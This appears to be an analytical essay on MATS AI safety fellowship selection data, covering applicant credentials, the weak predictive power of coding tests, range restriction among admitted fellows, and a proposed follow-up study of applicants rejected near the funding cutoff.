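It's hard to tell whether the average applicant got stronger, partly because degrees are only a rough guide to research ability. MATS concluded that applicants were slowly coming in with fewer formal credentials, but its table mostly shows the opposite. Between Summer 2024 and Winter 2026, the share at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28%, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. The doctoral share then dropped to 8% for Summer 2026, but that cohort's percentages add up to only 75%, so MATS seems to have no education level for a quarter of the applicants. The drop more likely reflects a change in how the form recorded degrees, since otherwise the number of doctoral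 applicants would have halved while the pool grew by 70%.

One commenter on Kidd's essay suggested that the applicant pool has become diluted. Fellowships could recruit their first cohorts from people who had cared about AI safety for years, but once those people had taken part, they had to find others for later, larger cohorts. This is plausible, and it could happen while the number of good applicants keeps rising.

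Returning applicants are another reason not to treat each year's pool as new. About 26% of Summer 2026 applicants had applied before. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, streams ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants.

MATS attributes most of this gap to the early stages of selection, but its figures don't support that. About 49% of returning applicants reached the empirical streams, compared with 31% of first-timers, or 1.6 times the rate. Among those who reached them, the streams ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers, or 1.8 times the rate. The two groups had nearly the same average score at that stage (2.51 and 2.44), so mentors apparently saw something in returning applicants that the score didn't capture.

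People who came close the first time may be more likely to try again, and some will have learned more about AI safety in between. Others may have become better at filling in the form. MATS asked only whether people had applied before, not when or how far they got, so it can't tell these explanations apart.

A year of low funding can improve the next year's applicant pool. Some of the good applicants the program couldn't afford to accept will apply again, so the next cohort will look stronger partly because of the earlier cut. Organizers could detect this effect by asking applicants when they last applied.

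### What applications predict

Applicants' coding test scores helped predict whom MATS admitted, but not how highly mentors rated the fellows' performance. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers the three cohorts from Winter 2024–25 to Winter 2026. When an applicant who passed mentors' selection was compared with a randomly chosen applicant who didn't, the successful one had the higher coding score 70–78% of the time. But among fellows, the correlations between coding scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02.

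For Summer 2026, MATS used its own version of the test. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* compared pairs of empirical applicants who had reached the streams, one ranked by a stream and one not. The ranked applicant had the higher coding score in 61% of pairs. Adding the test to the main score barely improved its predictions.

Publication record was a better predictor. In Summer 2025 and Winter 2026, central reviewers scored applicants on what they had published, and MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that these scores predicted both mentors' ratings and papers after the program. The link with later papers is unsurprising, since people who have published before tend to publish again. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that publication record contributed more to predicting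 later papers than any other single feature in those two cohorts, but one of the samples had only 21 people. The link with ratings is less certain, because MATS had these scores for just two cohorts and found no feature that was a strong predictor in all three cohorts it studied.

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application features together explained 8% of the variation in ratings in Winter 2024–25, 34% in Summer 2025 and 26% in Winter 2026. Its headline says the features explain less than 25%, but the Summer 2025 and Winter 2026 figures are higher than that.

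The headline may still be closer to the truth than the figures. In a sample of 55 to 67 fellows, a model with several predictors will match some chance patterns, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Judging by the technical notes, MATS appears to have used five predictors for the first cohort and nine for the others. The standard correction for this lowers the figures to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%. MATS doesn't mention such a correction, so it probably didn't base the headline on one.

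In MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, central reviewers' scores explained 16–18% of the variation in ratings, while a language model's counts of skills on applicants' résumés explained 5–6%. The full 2026 scoring system uses much more than these counts, so the comparison doesn't show that the system is worse than human review. But it is a reason to test an automated screen on past fellows before relying on it to save money on reviewers.

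In MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, Winter 2026 fellows with a reference from an AI safety organization had an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the others. But knowing about the reference didn't improve predictions of fellows' ratings once MATS had the central reviewers' scores.

### Why correlations shrink among admitted fellows

Mentors rate only the people who got in, which weakens all of these predictions of performance. An invented example with eight applicants shows why. The program admits the four with the highest test scores, and the last column gives how well each person would do as a fellow.

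| Applicant | Test score | Decision | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Rejected | 3 |
| B | 2 | Rejected | 1 |
| C | 3 | Rejected | 4 |
| D | 4 | Rejected | 2 |
| E | 5 | Admitted | 7 |
| F | 6 | Admitted | 5 |
| G | 7 | Admitted | 8 |
| H | 8 | Admitted | 6 |

Across all eight people, the correlation between test score and performance is 0.76. Everyone the program admitted would do better than everyone it rejected, so the test worked very well. But among the four fellows, the correlation is zero. The organizer never sees how the rejected applicants, A to D, would have done, and might conclude that the test is useless and drop it.

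This effect is called range restriction, and it weakens MATS's case for dropping the coding test. The results suggest that mentors shouldn't use small differences in coding scores to choose between good candidates, but they don't show that people with very low scores would have done just as well.

Selection can even produce a negative correlation between skills that are unrelated among applicants. A program might admit some people for their knowledge of AI safety despite mediocre coding scores, and others for their excellent programming although they know less about safety. Its fellows with higher coding scores would then tend to know less about safety. This could be why coding scores and ratings for safety knowledge had a correlation of −0.33 among Summer 2025 fellows.

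The 2026 score is a less clear example. Among all empirical applicants, those whom a stream ranked outscored those whom no stream ranked in 82% of pairs. Among those who reached the streams, this fell to 68%. But MATS points out that the 82% figure is partly automatic, because streams could not rank people whom the score had already eliminated.

Yale's effective altruism group had the same problem with an earlier fellowship, a discussion program for students. It found no correlation between interview scores and how involved fellows later became. In the comments on *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, one reader compared this to professional basketball, where height has little to do with pay because nearly all the players are tall. The organizers replied that in some semesters they had admitted most of the people they interviewed, so a narrow range of scores among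 fellows couldn't fully explain the result. Their samples were also too small to rule out a useful correlation. They still had a reasonable case for changing how they selected fellows, because interviews took a lot of time and some people who had barely got in became very involved. The following autumn they admitted everyone they interviewed.

Range restriction gets worse when funding is short, because a program with fewer places usually admits people from a narrower range. Its tests will then seem less predictive than the year before, even if they work just as well.

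### Following the people who just missed a place

An organizer has to look at rejected applicants to find out what a program loses when its funding is cut. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programs, including MATS, Astra and AI Safety Camp, and found that none had published a follow-up of rejected applicants or any other comparison group.

The data that programs publish is mostly about alumni. In the 2024 MATS alumni survey that asked about stipends, 78% of respondents said they were working or interning on alignment or researching it independently. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of over 600 profiles from nine fellowships, puts the share still in AI safety at around 80%. Neither figure shows how many would have entered the field without a fellowship.

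Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff, who should be very similar, and checking whether they work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. To study the effect of funding, an organizer could repeat the comparison in poorly funded and well-funded years.

For each cohort, the organizer would list the 30 lowest-ranked applicants it admitted and the 30 highest-ranked it rejected, including anyone a mentor wanted but the program couldn't fund. A panel would then rate all the applications together, without names, dates or decisions. Because the same panel rates every cohort at once, changes in mentors' standards can't affect the result. If the applicants rejected in a poorly funded year get higher ratings than those rejected in a fully funded year, the program turned away stronger people when money was short.

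Applicants' later careers show how much the cut harmed the field. If most of the applicants rejected in the lean year entered AI safety anyway, it did less harm than the ratings suggest. If they went into other work while similar applicants who were admitted stayed in the field, it did more. The organizer should decide what counts as success before anyone looks up the careers, and whoever looks them up shouldn't know who was admitted.

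Individual ratings are too unreliable to use alone. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who reassessed 60 junior colleagues. The average rating barely changed, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of 10, and one of the two strongest performers had first been rated "below average". Groups are easier to compare. If panel ratings vary about as much as mentors' ratings do, comparing two groups of 30 people would give a margin of error of about half a point. For career outcomes, the margin with groups of that size would be about 25 percentage points, so a program would need to combine several cohorts or pool its data with other fellowships.

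Some rejected applicants will later join Astra or another program, and others will return to the same one. The organizer should keep them in the rejected group even if they get in later. Otherwise, that group loses many of its best people and the fellowship looks more useful than it is. Applicants haven't necessarily agreed to take part in research, so Thomas-Walters recommends asking for permission on the application form and, for past applicants, either getting new consent or documenting a legal basis for using their data.

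Another objection is that the comparison covers only marginal candidates. One commenter who had worked with ML4Good, which runs short training courses, said a program exists mostly for its best three participants, who would never be near the cutoff. That is a good reason not to judge a whole fellowship by this comparison, but it is still useful for judging a modest funding cut, which mostly affects people near the cutoff.

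When another commenter suggested choosing fellows partly at random, Kidd answered that every cohort matters when advanced AI may be only a few years away, and that weaker fellows could waste top mentors' time. Thomas-Walters replied that reviewing past applicants wouldn't require mentors to take anyone they hadn't chosen.

MATS may already have the data it needs. In Winter 2023–24, it lacked the money for all the fellows its mentors wanted, but Kidd said it was not short of money for Summer 2024. It made offers for both cohorts more than 18 months ago. These applications will be harder to use than recent ones because each mentor judged them separately, without a common score. But if MATS kept a record of the people its mentors wanted but it couldn't fund, it could look up where they work now.
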